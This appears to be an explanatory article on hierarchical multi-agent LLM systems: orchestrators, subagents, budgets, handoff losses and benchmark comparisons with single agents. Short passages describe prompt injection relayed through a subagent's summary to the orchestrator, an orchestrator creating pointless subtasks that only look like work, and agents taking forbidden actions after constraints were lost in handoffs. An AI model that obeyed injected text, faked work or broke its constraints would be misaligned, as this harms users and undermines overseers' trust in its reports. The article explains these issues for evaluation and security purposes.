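# Hierarchical multi-agent LLM systems: capability gains, safety evaluation and security

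## What a hierarchical multi-agent system is

A hierarchical multi-agent system is a group of AI agents in which one agent plans a job, hands parts of it to the others and combines their results. Each agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage) that uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The agents may all be copies of the same model. Companies sell these systems for writing software, searching the web and drafting documents. The systems also interest safety evaluators, because a team can sometimes finish work that the same model fails to finish alone, and security researchers, because an attacker can try to tamper with the messages between agents.

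### From a model to an agent, and from an agent to a team

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Its context is the text available to it when it produces its next output, and has a maximum length. If a user asks for a company's revenue last year, the model can answer only from its training or from whatever the user has pasted in.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a document, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model then uses the longer context to choose its next action, and the loop continues until the model signals that the job is finished or a limit is reached. The surrounding software, which supplies the prompts, tools, memory and control flow, is called the harness, though some researchers call it a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and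 colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline for repairing software, has a harness of only about 100 lines of code, made up of a loop, a prompt template, one tool, a list of messages and two limits.

Those limits are part of the budget, which is the amount of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), model calls, time or money that a system may use on a task. Each pass through the loop uses at least one model call.

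The second level arrives when the harness gives an agent one more tool, a tool that starts another agent. The agent that divides the job, assigns the parts and combines the results is the orchestrator. An agent that receives one part and reports back is a subagent, and it usually has its own context. Barbaste and colleagues list orchestration as one of seven subsystems of a harness, next to such things as memory and permissions. So a hierarchy is something engineers build around a model, and they can build it without retraining the model at all. (Barbaste and colleagues keep the word "orchestrator" for a program that runs several complete harnesses from above. The commoner meaning is the agent that delegates.)

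### Three annual reports

Suppose a user wants to compare the revenue, debt and main risks listed in the annual reports of three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. A single agent would search Alder's report and read some of its pages, then do the same for Birch's and Cedar's. By the time it wrote the comparison, its context would hold pages from all three reports along with every failed search.

With a hierarchy, the orchestrator reads the user's request and writes three briefs. Each brief names one company, lists the figures to find, specifies the currency and year, and requires page references. The subagent assigned to Birch starts with its brief and its tools. It doesn't see the other two reports or subagents, and its only information about the user's request comes from the brief. It may need a dozen steps to find the debt figure in a footnote, but it returns perhaps ten lines containing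 the figures, risks and page references.

The orchestrator's context then contains the request, the three briefs it wrote and three short summaries, but none of the reports' pages. If the summaries show that Birch's financial year ends in June and the other two companies' years end in December, the orchestrator can send the Birch subagent a follow-up question before writing the comparison. But if Birch restated last year's revenue and the subagent left that out, the orchestrator could not detect the omission from its context.

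Such a job can also be divided in ways other than by company. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, gives a finance example in which one subagent covers regulation and news, another covers company filings, and a third assesses the effect on operations. An orchestrator then combines their findings.

### The formal description

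Kim and colleagues write an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω).

- A is the set of agents, a₁ to aₙ. With one member it is a single-agent system, with more than one a multi-agent system.
- E is the environment that the agents share. In the example, this is the three reports and whatever the tools can reach.
- C is the communication topology, a list of which agents can send messages to which.
- Ω is the orchestration policy. It settles how the system combines the subagents' outputs, whether the orchestrator can overrule them, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when to stop.

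Each agent in turn has four parts: a reasoning policy Φ (normally the language model), a set of possible tool calls, an internal memory M and a decision function π, which turns a history into the next action. The history h begins with the task and nothing else. At step t the agent chooses an action αₜ = π(hₜ), the environment returns an observation oₜ = E(αₜ), and the harness appends the pair to the history:

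hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

When the history outgrows the context window, the harness truncates it. For the Birch subagent, αₜ might be a search for "long-term debt" and oₜ the passage it returns. A lone agent and a member of a team follow the same rule, but a team has several histories, and one agent's findings enter another's history only if a message includes them.

The formal description helps determine whether an agent that checks its own work counts as a multi-agent system. In self-reflection, an agent writes a draft, criticises it and writes a better one. Kim and colleagues do not count this as collaboration, because perception, planning and action all stay in one sequential loop under one model instance. The set A still has one member, which reviews the draft with its whole history in context, including any wrong turns. If the harness instead passes the draft to a second agent with a fresh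 history, the system has two agents, even when both run the same model. The two setups can look alike from outside, since the harness may call one model twice with different prompts in either case. Under the formal description, they differ in whether there is one history or two.

### Five arrangements and their model calls

Kim and colleagues compare five arrangements, which differ mainly in C and Ω. In the formulas, k is the maximum number of steps an agent takes (per round, where there are rounds), n is the number of working agents, d is the number of debate rounds, r is the number of orchestration rounds, and p is the number of rounds of messages between peers. The last column applies the formulas to their experimental settings, which used three working agents in the standard teams.

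| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Model calls, to order of magnitude | Ceiling at the study's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | k | 10 |
| Independent | Each agent sends its result to an aggregator | nk + 1 | 31, if each agent may take ten steps |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | dnk + 1 | 28 |
| Centralized | The orchestrator with each subagent | rnk + r | 50 |
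| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each subagent, plus some subagents with each other | rnk + r + p | 50, plus the calls between peers |

The centralized figure comes from five rounds in which three subagents take up to three steps each, for 45 calls, plus one orchestrator call per round. The decentralized figure comes from three debate rounds with the same three agents and three steps, for 27 calls, plus one to produce the final answer. Both are rough ceilings, because the formulas give orders of growth and omit constant factors. For the hybrid arrangement, the study's text gives a steeper expression, (r + p)nk, which treats a peer round as using as many calls as an orchestrated one. The annual-report job, with its follow-up to Birch, has two rounds (r = 2), so its ceiling is 6k + 2 calls, though only one subagent has work in the second round.

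A system can make more calls without using more computation in total. Kim and colleagues matched the total reasoning tokens across arrangements, at an average of 4,800 per trial, so a team had to divide the same number of tokens among more agents. Users of commercial products don't have to keep the total equal, and a team generally costs them more.

The centralized and hybrid arrangements are the two hierarchical ones of the five. In both, an orchestrator assigns work and reviews the results before deciding what happens next. The independent arrangement's aggregator assigns no work, so the arrangement isn't hierarchical, though it can look that way because all the outputs end up in one place. In the study, this aggregator only joined the outputs, without voting or cross-checking, so that the researchers could see what parallel work achieves by itself. In the decentralized arrangement, the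 agents debate until they reach a consensus, and none of them is in charge.

### One model or several, fixed teams and improvised ones

Whatever its communication structure, a team may consist of copies of one model, each with a different brief, or it may mix models, for instance an expensive one as orchestrator and cheap ones as subagents. Kim and colleagues used one model per team in their main experiments, then tried thirteen mixed teams, some of which put a weak orchestrator over strong subagents. If a team of copies scores better than a single agent using that model, the gain must come from the harness, the budget or the division of labour, whereas a mixed team's gain may simply come from its strongest member.

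Commercial products let subagents use the same model as the main agent or a different one. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent runs on the main conversation's model unless the user or the delegating model picks another, according to the documentation page *Create custom subagents*. OpenAI describes the same default for Codex, its coding agent, and suggests a lighter model for subagents that do quick scans or sift long files.

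Systems also differ in who designs the team. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a programmer set it up in advance, with three subagents and at most five rounds for every task. MetaGPT, an earlier system for software development, likewise gives its agents set roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. Alternatively, the model can decide during the task whether to delegate, how many subagents to start and what to tell them, while the harness sets only the outer limits.

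Among current products, Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, probably gives its orchestrator the most freedom. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes an orchestrator that directs up to 300 subagents with no predefined roles or workflow. The system now runs on the company's Kimi K3 model. In one showcase job, 300 subagents searched in parallel for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. Moonshot AI says it had to train against two misuses of this freedom, in which the orchestrator either hands the whole job to one subagent or creates pointless subtasks that only give the appearance of work. The training rewards real parallel work and completed subtasks as well as a good final result. Only the orchestrator is trained on these rewards, and the subagents stay unchanged.

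Claude Code makes its own decisions about delegation on a smaller scale. The user, or Anthropic, writes a short description of each kind of subagent, and the model delegates when a task matches one. Built-in kinds include a read-only subagent that explores a body of code and returns its findings. Subagents can also start subagents of their own, so the hierarchy can have more than two levels. OpenAI gives its models less freedom to delegate unasked. In ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, the model waits for the user to ask for delegation at most settings. At the highest setting, Ultra, it can delegate unasked when parallel agents would significantly improve speed or quality. Local versions of Codex delegate on request or when a project's stored instructions call for it. OpenAI warns that runs with subagents use more tokens than comparable single-agent runs, because each subagent makes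 its own model and tool calls.

Hierarchical multi-agent systems are no longer only for specialists. Codex has subagents switched on by default, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents now widely support the pattern. More than 5 million people use Codex every week, over a million of them for work other than software development, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*. These figures count users, not delegated jobs, so the share of work that goes to subagents remains unknown. Some coding agents still don't use subagents. Aider, one of the eleven that Barbaste and colleagues examined, has a single agent by design.

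### Elicitation and attack surface

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a test. Its methods include better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts, a larger budget and putting the model in a team. Because the hierarchy is part of the harness, an evaluator can put an unchanged model in a hierarchy and get a different score, higher on some tasks and lower on others, as Kim and colleagues found. An evaluator who gives a lone agent the three annual reports has therefore measured the model in one harness on one budget. This limitation matters little for a comparison of company accounts, but it may matter a great deal for a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, since the people who later use the model can choose a different harness and spend more.

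A system's attack surface is all the points at which an adversary can influence it. For a lone agent on the annual-report job, these are the user's request, the three documents and the tools. The team has all of those, plus three briefs, three summaries and any files that the agents share. Suppose an attacker tries prompt injection, hiding an instruction in Birch's report in the hope that an agent will obey it as if the user had given it. A lone agent would read the instruction in the report itself. In the team, the Birch subagent may include it in its summary, and the orchestrator would then receive it as a finding, without seeing the original page. Dividing the work can also limit what an attacker can do. A subagent that only reads a report doesn't need to send email or alter files, and Claude Code lets the user withhold the tools for doing so. By default, though, a custom subagent in Claude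 Code inherits nearly all the tools of the main conversation.

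## How dividing work among agents can raise performance

When a team made of copies of one model outscores a single copy, the gain can come from what each copy has in its context, how many attempts the system makes, which tools and documents each copy gets, or whether a second copy checks the work. All of these depend on messages between agents, and messages lose information. In a long chain of steps, losing a few percent per message is enough to cancel a large gain.

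### Separate contexts

In the annual-report job, each subagent read one company's report and the orchestrator read only the subagents' summaries. Shorter contexts help because models tend to perform worse as their context grows, and because they lose material once the context exceeds its limit. This division fails when the parts depend on each other. For example, a footnote in Birch's report may matter only because of a figure in Cedar's, and neither subagent has any reason to mention it.

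*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate the benefit of separate contexts. Each test item is a job already broken into subtasks, with a map of which subtasks need the results of which others. The model under test only writes a plan, which assigns subtasks to agents and specifies which results pass between agents and how much of each result survives compression. A program with fixed rules then simulates the plan and gives each subtask a quality score between 0 and 1, based on the quality of the results that reach it. If the plan doesn't pass on a needed result, the program counts that result at half value. The 240 jobs in the main experiments have 10 to 100 subtasks each and come from datasets on finance, data-science code, research papers and databases.

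On 50 of these jobs, the researchers compared a team with a single agent under four context limits.

| Context limit per agent | Quality, single agent | Quality, team |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0.423 | 0.725 |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.649 | 0.821 |
| 64,000 tokens | 0.792 | 0.852 |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.852 | 0.859 |

With a 16,000-token context window, the single agent has to compress its history repeatedly, while the team avoids most of that compression. With a 128,000-token window, the team's lead almost disappears, and the single agent does better on jobs of up to 50 subtasks. The benefit therefore depends on how large the job is relative to the context window, and longer windows shrink it. The simulator applies no penalty to a long context that still fits in the window. Real models often degrade before they reach the window's limit, so a real single agent's disadvantage may begin earlier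 than the table suggests.

Ren and colleagues compared the simulation's scores with the quality of real runs in Claude Code and found a correlation of 0.816 (p = 0.047), but over only six models. Leaving out one model gives a correlation between 0.42 and 0.95, depending on the model. The simulated time and token costs did not track the real ones. The simulation is probably still good enough to screen plans cheaply before real runs, which is how the researchers recommend using it.

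### Parallel attempts and the selection problem

An orchestrator can also give several agents the same task and let them work without seeing each other. The input is one task statement, and the output is k candidate answers. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

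pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model answers correctly one time in five (p = 0.2), the probability that at least one of five independent attempts (k = 5) is correct is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

Pass@k can also mean the measured share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. If p is an average over many tasks, the formula tends to overstate this share. Suppose the model succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average is still 20%, but five attempts solve only 46% of the tasks, because more attempts don't help with the half that the model never solves.

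The user needs one answer, however, so the system must choose among the five candidates. An orchestrator that picks at random is right 20% of the time, the same as a single attempt, but the system uses five times the compute. To reach the full 67%, it must recognize a right answer whenever it has one. A test suite can do this for some code, but there may be no comparable check for a question about the best treatment for a patient. A majority vote helps if the wrong answers differ from one another, but if the model gives the same wrong answer in the other 80% of its attempts, a majority of five is right only about 6% of the time.

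Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, measured how much a team can lose when it chooses among candidate answers. They had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) work together on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each agent could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, any new answer restarted the voting, and the agent whose answer won wrote the final response. No agent was in charge, but an orchestrator faces the same choice among candidates. At least one agent had the right answer on 95.5% of the questions, but the team gave the right answer on only 87.4%. The best model alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 85.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the team's score (p = 0.63).

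If the four models erred independently at the rates they showed alone, at least one would be right on 99.9% of the questions, but the actual figure was 95.5%. Hard questions are hard for all four models, and the agents could also see each other's answers during the run, which may have made their answers more alike.

In one failed case, the team rejected a correct answer from one of its agents. The question was how many of six stars a certain telescope instrument could detect. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered two, having worked out that the star Canopus is bright enough to saturate the detector. According to the researchers, the other three agents overlooked saturation and answered three, and the team adopted Gemini's more detailed-looking analysis. But the justification the researchers quote for this choice attributes to the winning answer the point about Canopus that it had supposedly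 missed, so the agents may have been confused about who had argued what when they voted.

Voting rules also affect the outcome. When agents could see the votes already cast, the first answer to receive a vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. When they could see which model had written each answer, ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2% of questions, because more agents voted for their own answers. Instead of holding a vote, Zhou and Chan (2026), in *ORCH*, choose agents by a running average of each one's accuracy, cost and speed. They note that measuring accuracy requires known right answers, so a live system would need a substitute signal.

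### Specialization by prompt, tools and documents

Copies of one model can also do different jobs. The orchestrator, or the engineer who designs the team, gives each subagent a role prompt, a few tools and the documents for its part. A prompt that calls a model a tax lawyer may bring out habits the model already has, but won't teach it new law. The documents can add knowledge, and a short list of tools gives the subagent fewer wrong ones to choose. HPTSA, a research system that attacks websites, relies on this specialization and equips each subagent for one class of software flaw.

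Specialization fails when the orchestrator gives a subagent the wrong material. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026), a benchmark of 110 scenarios, measures how well models avoid this mistake. Each scenario lists two to six roles and a shuffled set of 7 to 13 pieces of information, and the model must give every role what it needs for its job and nothing more. In one scenario, a theorist and a coder work on a mathematical problem, each with their own reviewer, while a dispatcher runs the loop. The theory reviewer should get the instructions for judging the theory, but the theorist should not. Every scenario also contains one distractor, typically advice on writing good prompts, which the orchestrator can use but no subagent needs.

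The model does each scenario in two formats. In one it only lists which pieces go to which role, and in the other it writes the actual prompts. An answer passes if no role has a piece missing or a piece too many. Across 33 commercial models, the average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 led with 62.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 32.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8, a strong coding model, managed 13.9%. In the listing format, models misplaced on average 2.2 pieces per scenario. (Sun and colleagues report this as a leakage of 217.9%, which is a count of events and can exceed 100%.)

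A single mistake fails a scenario, so the pass rates look worse than the individual decisions behind them. In the listing format, Opus 4.8 delivered 95.3% of the required pieces, and 94.3% of the pieces it handed out were in the right place, but it passed only 17.7% of the scenarios. Whether a mistake matters depends on the piece involved. Formatting advice in a coder's prompt is probably harmless, but if the orchestrator gives the coder the private tests meant for the reviewer, the coder can write code that passes those tests without solving the problem. Omissions particularly affect reviewers. Depending on the team's layout, models left the shared background out of 17% to 45% of the reviewer roles that needed it, so those reviewers would have to judge the work without knowing its purpose.

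Sun and colleagues scored the prompts without running the subagents, so the benchmark does not measure how often these errors spoil a job. The five researchers also wrote the answer key themselves, and other people might draw some boundaries differently. The scoring program is less of a concern because it agreed with human labels on 712 of 716 test rows.

### Checking by a second agent

A checker agent receives another agent's finished work, the task it should satisfy and, ideally, something to test it against. It accepts the work or rejects it with reasons, and after a rejection the first agent tries again. A checker that starts with a fresh history has none of the first agent's wrong turns in its context. But if it runs the same model, it has the same gaps in its knowledge and will tend to miss the errors that come from them. Outside evidence helps with this, for example when the checker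 runs the code or opens the cited page.

Checkers fail by accepting bad work and by rejecting good work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence. In another case from the paper, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. Outright rejection of good work seems rarer, at least on simple questions. In *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), orchestrators reviewed subagents' answers to factual questions and disputed only 0.2% to 0.3% of the correct ones. In one case, a subagent looked up a novel and correctly reported that it came out in 2016, but the orchestrator, which had no web access and remembered the date as 2022, concluded that the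 subagent was wrong.

Adding a checker can make a multi-step job more likely to succeed. If a job has ten sequential steps, any error ruins the result, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the agent completes the job correctly with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A checker that catches 80% of errors and allows one retry per step improves these odds. The probability that the first attempt fails, the checker catches the error and the retry succeeds is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.038. This raises the success rate to 98.8% for each step and 89% for the whole job.

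So far, we have assumed that moving work between agents has no downside. Suppose instead that each step involves a handoff, which has a small probability of dropping or distorting something essential.

| Arrangement | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no checker | 95.0% | 60% |
| Checker and one retry, lossless handoffs | 98.8% | 89% |
| The same, with 3% lost per handoff | 95.8% | 65% |
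| The same, with 5% lost per handoff | 93.9% | 53% |

The team is barely better than the lone agent at a loss of 3%, equal to it at about 3.8%, and worse at 5%.

These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent, that a retry succeeds as often as the first attempt, that the checker never rejects correct work, and that it never catches a handoff loss. If the retry works only half the time, because the same model tends to repeat its mistake, the checked job without handoff losses succeeds 74% of the time rather than 89%. If instead the checker rejects a tenth of correct work, that job succeeds 84% of the time. Fewer handoffs help a lot. A team that checks every step but hands work over only twice, with a 5% loss each time, finishes 80% of its jobs.

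*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a user's intent. If each agent in a chain has a 97% chance of preserving the intent, a chain of ten agents has about a 26% chance of losing it.

There seems to be no general measurement of the loss per handoff in real teams, but *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) gives a rough sense of scale. In its simulations, models worked on documents through 20 successive interactions. The documents degraded by 25% on average with frontier models and by 50% across all the models tested. At a constant rate, that is a loss of about 1.4% and 3.4% per interaction. The comparison is loose because these are editing losses on a graded scale, while the calculation above assumes fatal errors between agents, but it suggests that losses of a few percent are realistic. The exception was Python code, which 17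 of the 19 models handled without loss.

### What goes wrong in delegation

Stojanovska and colleagues compared a single agent with a team on tasks that divide cleanly into independent parts, such as finding the publication years of five books or the growth rates of four economies. The single agent had web search and did the whole task. The team's orchestrator had no web search and had to pass each item to a subagent that did. Both setups used the same model. Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, the team did worse than the single agent in 21, better in 10 and the same in one. On facts from before the model's training ended, both averaged 77% accuracy. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the team 66%. The team did worse even though it was allowed more searches in total, with a separate limit for each subagent.

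Much of the trouble arose because the orchestrator added its own guesses to the instructions. Asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent correctly answered 2015 for the song, which left the user's question unanswered. Such additions usually helped with older books, because the model recognized the title. But when GPT-5 was forced to delegate questions about books published after its training, only 6% of the labels it attached (novel, film, song) were correct. A lone agent can make the same bad guess in a search query, but it then sees the results next to the original question and can notice the mistake.

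Delegation hurt some models, but Qwen3-30B, the weakest of the four when it worked alone, gained from forced delegation in six of its eight conditions. This fits the idea that separate contexts help most when a model struggles with long ones, though four models are too few to establish it.

Subagents also left out information when they reported back to the orchestrator. They often didn't mention that a web page had blocked access, and the orchestrator then sent another subagent to the same page. Lone agents got 73% of the items right after being blocked, compared with 54% for the delegating team. Telling subagents to report their failures helped only a little.

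Sometimes a handoff loses a rule. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether constraints on a workflow stay binding after a handoff. They did in every episode when the next agent received the original state directly. With a light summary, the constraints were no longer binding in 25% of episodes, though no agent took a forbidden action as a result. With an ordinary handoff, they were no longer binding in any episode, and the next agent took a forbidden action in 54% of them. The loss is harder for a checker to catch with light summaries, because the result looks fine even when the rule is no longer binding.

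Handoffs also lose information when the subagent hasn't yet worked out what matters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. Depending on the model, the notes failed to carry over 19% to 48% of what the model learned with its full history. A human designer could fit all the rules of each world into 300 characters, so the length limit doesn't explain the loss.

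Liu then separated the causes. A fresh agent that received the full record of earlier rounds did as well as the agent that had taken part in them, so changing agents did not itself lower performance. Compressing the record once into a note did lower it. For the two strongest models, the largest loss came from summarizing a note that was already a summary. On the worlds where these models had lost most, they regained 70% and 82% of the loss when each writer could consult the full record, with the note no longer than before. More elaborate instructions to the writer barely helped. The worlds are artificial, and Liu does not claim that the size of the loss carries over to real work, but agents can easily keep the raw record and write each summary from it rather than from the previous summary. An information-theoretic argument for single agents starts from a related point, that a summary cannot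 contain more about the task than the history behind it.

In OrchBench, the gap between planners widened as jobs grew. With 10 subtasks, every planner left out fewer than 0.5 needed transfers per job on average. With 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro left out 0.07 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini left out 22.7. The share of needed transfers that a plan included predicted quality at every job size, while the number of agents did not predict it at all for the largest jobs in the main experiment. The link between transfers and quality is partly built in, because the simulator halves the value of any omitted transfer. When Ren and colleagues switched off that penalty, the quality gap between Gemini and Doubao fell from 0.247 to 0.011. Real runs on 20 tasks give better evidence. When the simulator could add at most one transfer to each team's plan, the average score rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5, with another language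 model as the judge.

Duplicated work raises spending more than it reduces accuracy. The orchestrators in *Lost in Delegation* sent an item out again in 6% to 9% of cases where the answer was already correct, and GPT-5 did this much more often on some datasets. In OrchBench, raising the cap on agents from 16 to 64 more than doubled the number in use but barely changed the scores.

### A taxonomy of failures

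The best-known attempt to classify such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers observed that teams often score little better than single agents on popular benchmarks, and read records of complete runs to find out why. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. Annotators developed the categories on 150 records and agreed closely on how to apply them (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The current version of the paper covers more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the share of failures in each category from the earlier version, which drew on about 200 records. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy to the failures of a different system.

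| Group | Examples of failure modes | Share in the earlier version of MAST | Share in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result | 21.3% | 23.5% |

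The two sets of shares are close, which gives mild support to the categories. The shares count failures but don't establish their causes, and a lone agent can also disobey its instructions or stop too early, so not every failure counted results from using a team. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labelled all 1,642 records, so the shares in the current version also depend on how that model classifies failures. The taxonomy also reflects teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some of its failure modes, such as a lost conversation history, don't arise when every agent holds its own context, and that other failures arise only then.

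Cemri and colleagues concluded that better base models would not be enough to remove these failures, and that teams would also have to be better organized. Later results mostly support this. In Liu's worlds, stronger models handed over a larger share of what they had learned, but they still lost information in harder worlds that weaker models couldn't learn at all. In PerspectiveGap, the two best GPT-5.6 models scored 42.7% and 35.7%, well below the older GPT-5.5.

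## Teams against single agents on equal budgets

A team of agents nearly always uses more tokens than one agent, so a higher score may come mostly from the extra tokens rather than the division of labour. Anthropic reported a large gain from using several agents in its multi-agent research system, described in June 2025, but the comparison did not match token budgets. Kim and colleagues cite a figure of 15 times more tokens from the same account, without naming the baseline. Tran and Kiela (2026) note in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that Anthropic itself attributes much of the advantage to extra computation. Comparisons are harder still when a model has been trained to delegate. Moonshot AI rewards its orchestrator for parallel work during training, so a gain over an ordinary model could come from the training, the team or the budget.

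*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for reading such comparisons. To show that communication between agents helps, a researcher needs a team that beats a baseline without communication, and the baseline's budget must be at least as large as the team's. To show that communication doesn't help, the researcher needs a baseline that does as well or better on no more than the team's budget. "Budget" can mean thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, or calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalize all six, so the researcher has to choose which ones to match before seeing the results.

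The size of a fair baseline can be surprising. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on each agent reads the other agents' latest messages. Let r be the share of one ordinary attempt's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to reads. The debate then uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 10 + 10 = 20. A fair rival to that debate is a majority vote over 20 attempts, but researchers often compare debates with a single answer.

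The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025) in which five agents debated. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote over the five agents' initial answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate used more compute than the vote and was about three points less accurate.

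### Six benchmarks with tools

Exam questions like those leave out much of what agents do, such as searching, running code and reacting to the results. Kim and colleagues compared single agents and teams on tasks that require these. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, each with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two benchmarks used only eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7, so there were 260 configurations in total.

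The table gives success rates averaged over models. Percentage changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so the 80.8% gain on Finance Agent is 28 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tasks per configuration | Single agent | Centralized team | Best team result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an analyst's questions) | 50 | 0.349 | 0.631 (+80.8%) | Centralized |
| BrowseComp-Plus (facts spread over web pages) | 100 | 0.318 | about 0.32 (+0.2%) | Decentralized, 0.347 (+9.2%) |
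| WorkBench (office tasks) | 100 | 0.629 | 0.621 (−1.2%) | Decentralized, 0.664 (+5.6%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 20 | 0.522 | 0.506 (−3.1%) | Hybrid, 0.511 (−2.1%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 20 | 0.344 | 0.278 (−19.2%) | Independent, 0.350 (+1.7%) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 100 | 0.568 | 0.282 (−50.3%) | Hybrid, 0.346 (−39.1%) |

Every kind of team gained at least 57% on Finance Agent and lost at least 39% on PlanCraft, where independent teams lost 70%. The average effect of using a team over all six benchmarks was −0.3%, but almost none of the individual results were close to that average.

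Records of the runs help explain the losses on PlanCraft. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The recipe takes one lookup and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two tasks didn't need their own agents. The team spent much of its budget on messages about those two tasks.

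Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations as well as reasoning tokens, but the budgets were probably less equal than this suggests. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralized teams 27.7. Single agents also achieved 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens with almost the same overall success rate (46.6% against 46.3%), so the centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens, by whatever token count that ratio is based on.

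Under the PACE rule, the unequal budgets strengthen the PlanCraft result, because the teams lost despite taking more turns. They weaken the Finance Agent result, because a single agent that took as many turns as a team might have closed part of the gap.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also tried to predict when a team is worthwhile. They fitted a regression for the success rate of a system, using the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single-agent baseline on the task and several measures of coordination. Two of the coefficients produce the threshold. The number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) has a coefficient of 0.040, and its product with the single-agent baseline has one of −0.236. The predicted effect of adding agents is therefore proportional to

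0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single-agent baseline, measured in standard deviations from its average. The effect is zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Below that rate more agents raise the predicted score, and above it they lower it.

This threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. With the other coefficient held fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.66 above it.

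There is also some doubt about whether the effect is real. The −0.236 coefficient looks significant at first (p = 0.004), but the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and configurations on the same benchmark tend to resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105. They still call capability saturation their most robust finding, because the baseline's own coefficient remains significant after the correction. But that coefficient is positive (0.250) and shows only that systems do better on tasks where a lone agent does well, which isn't evidence of saturation. Another result gives indirect support, since arrangements that score badly on a measure of error propagation do relatively worse where the baseline is high, and this effect remains significant after the correction (p = 0.030).

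The full regression explains only about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fit (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler regression with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little. The full regression does better at ranking arrangements, picking the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, against 54% for a rule based on capability alone. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash), it wrongly ranked the hybrid team first for all three.

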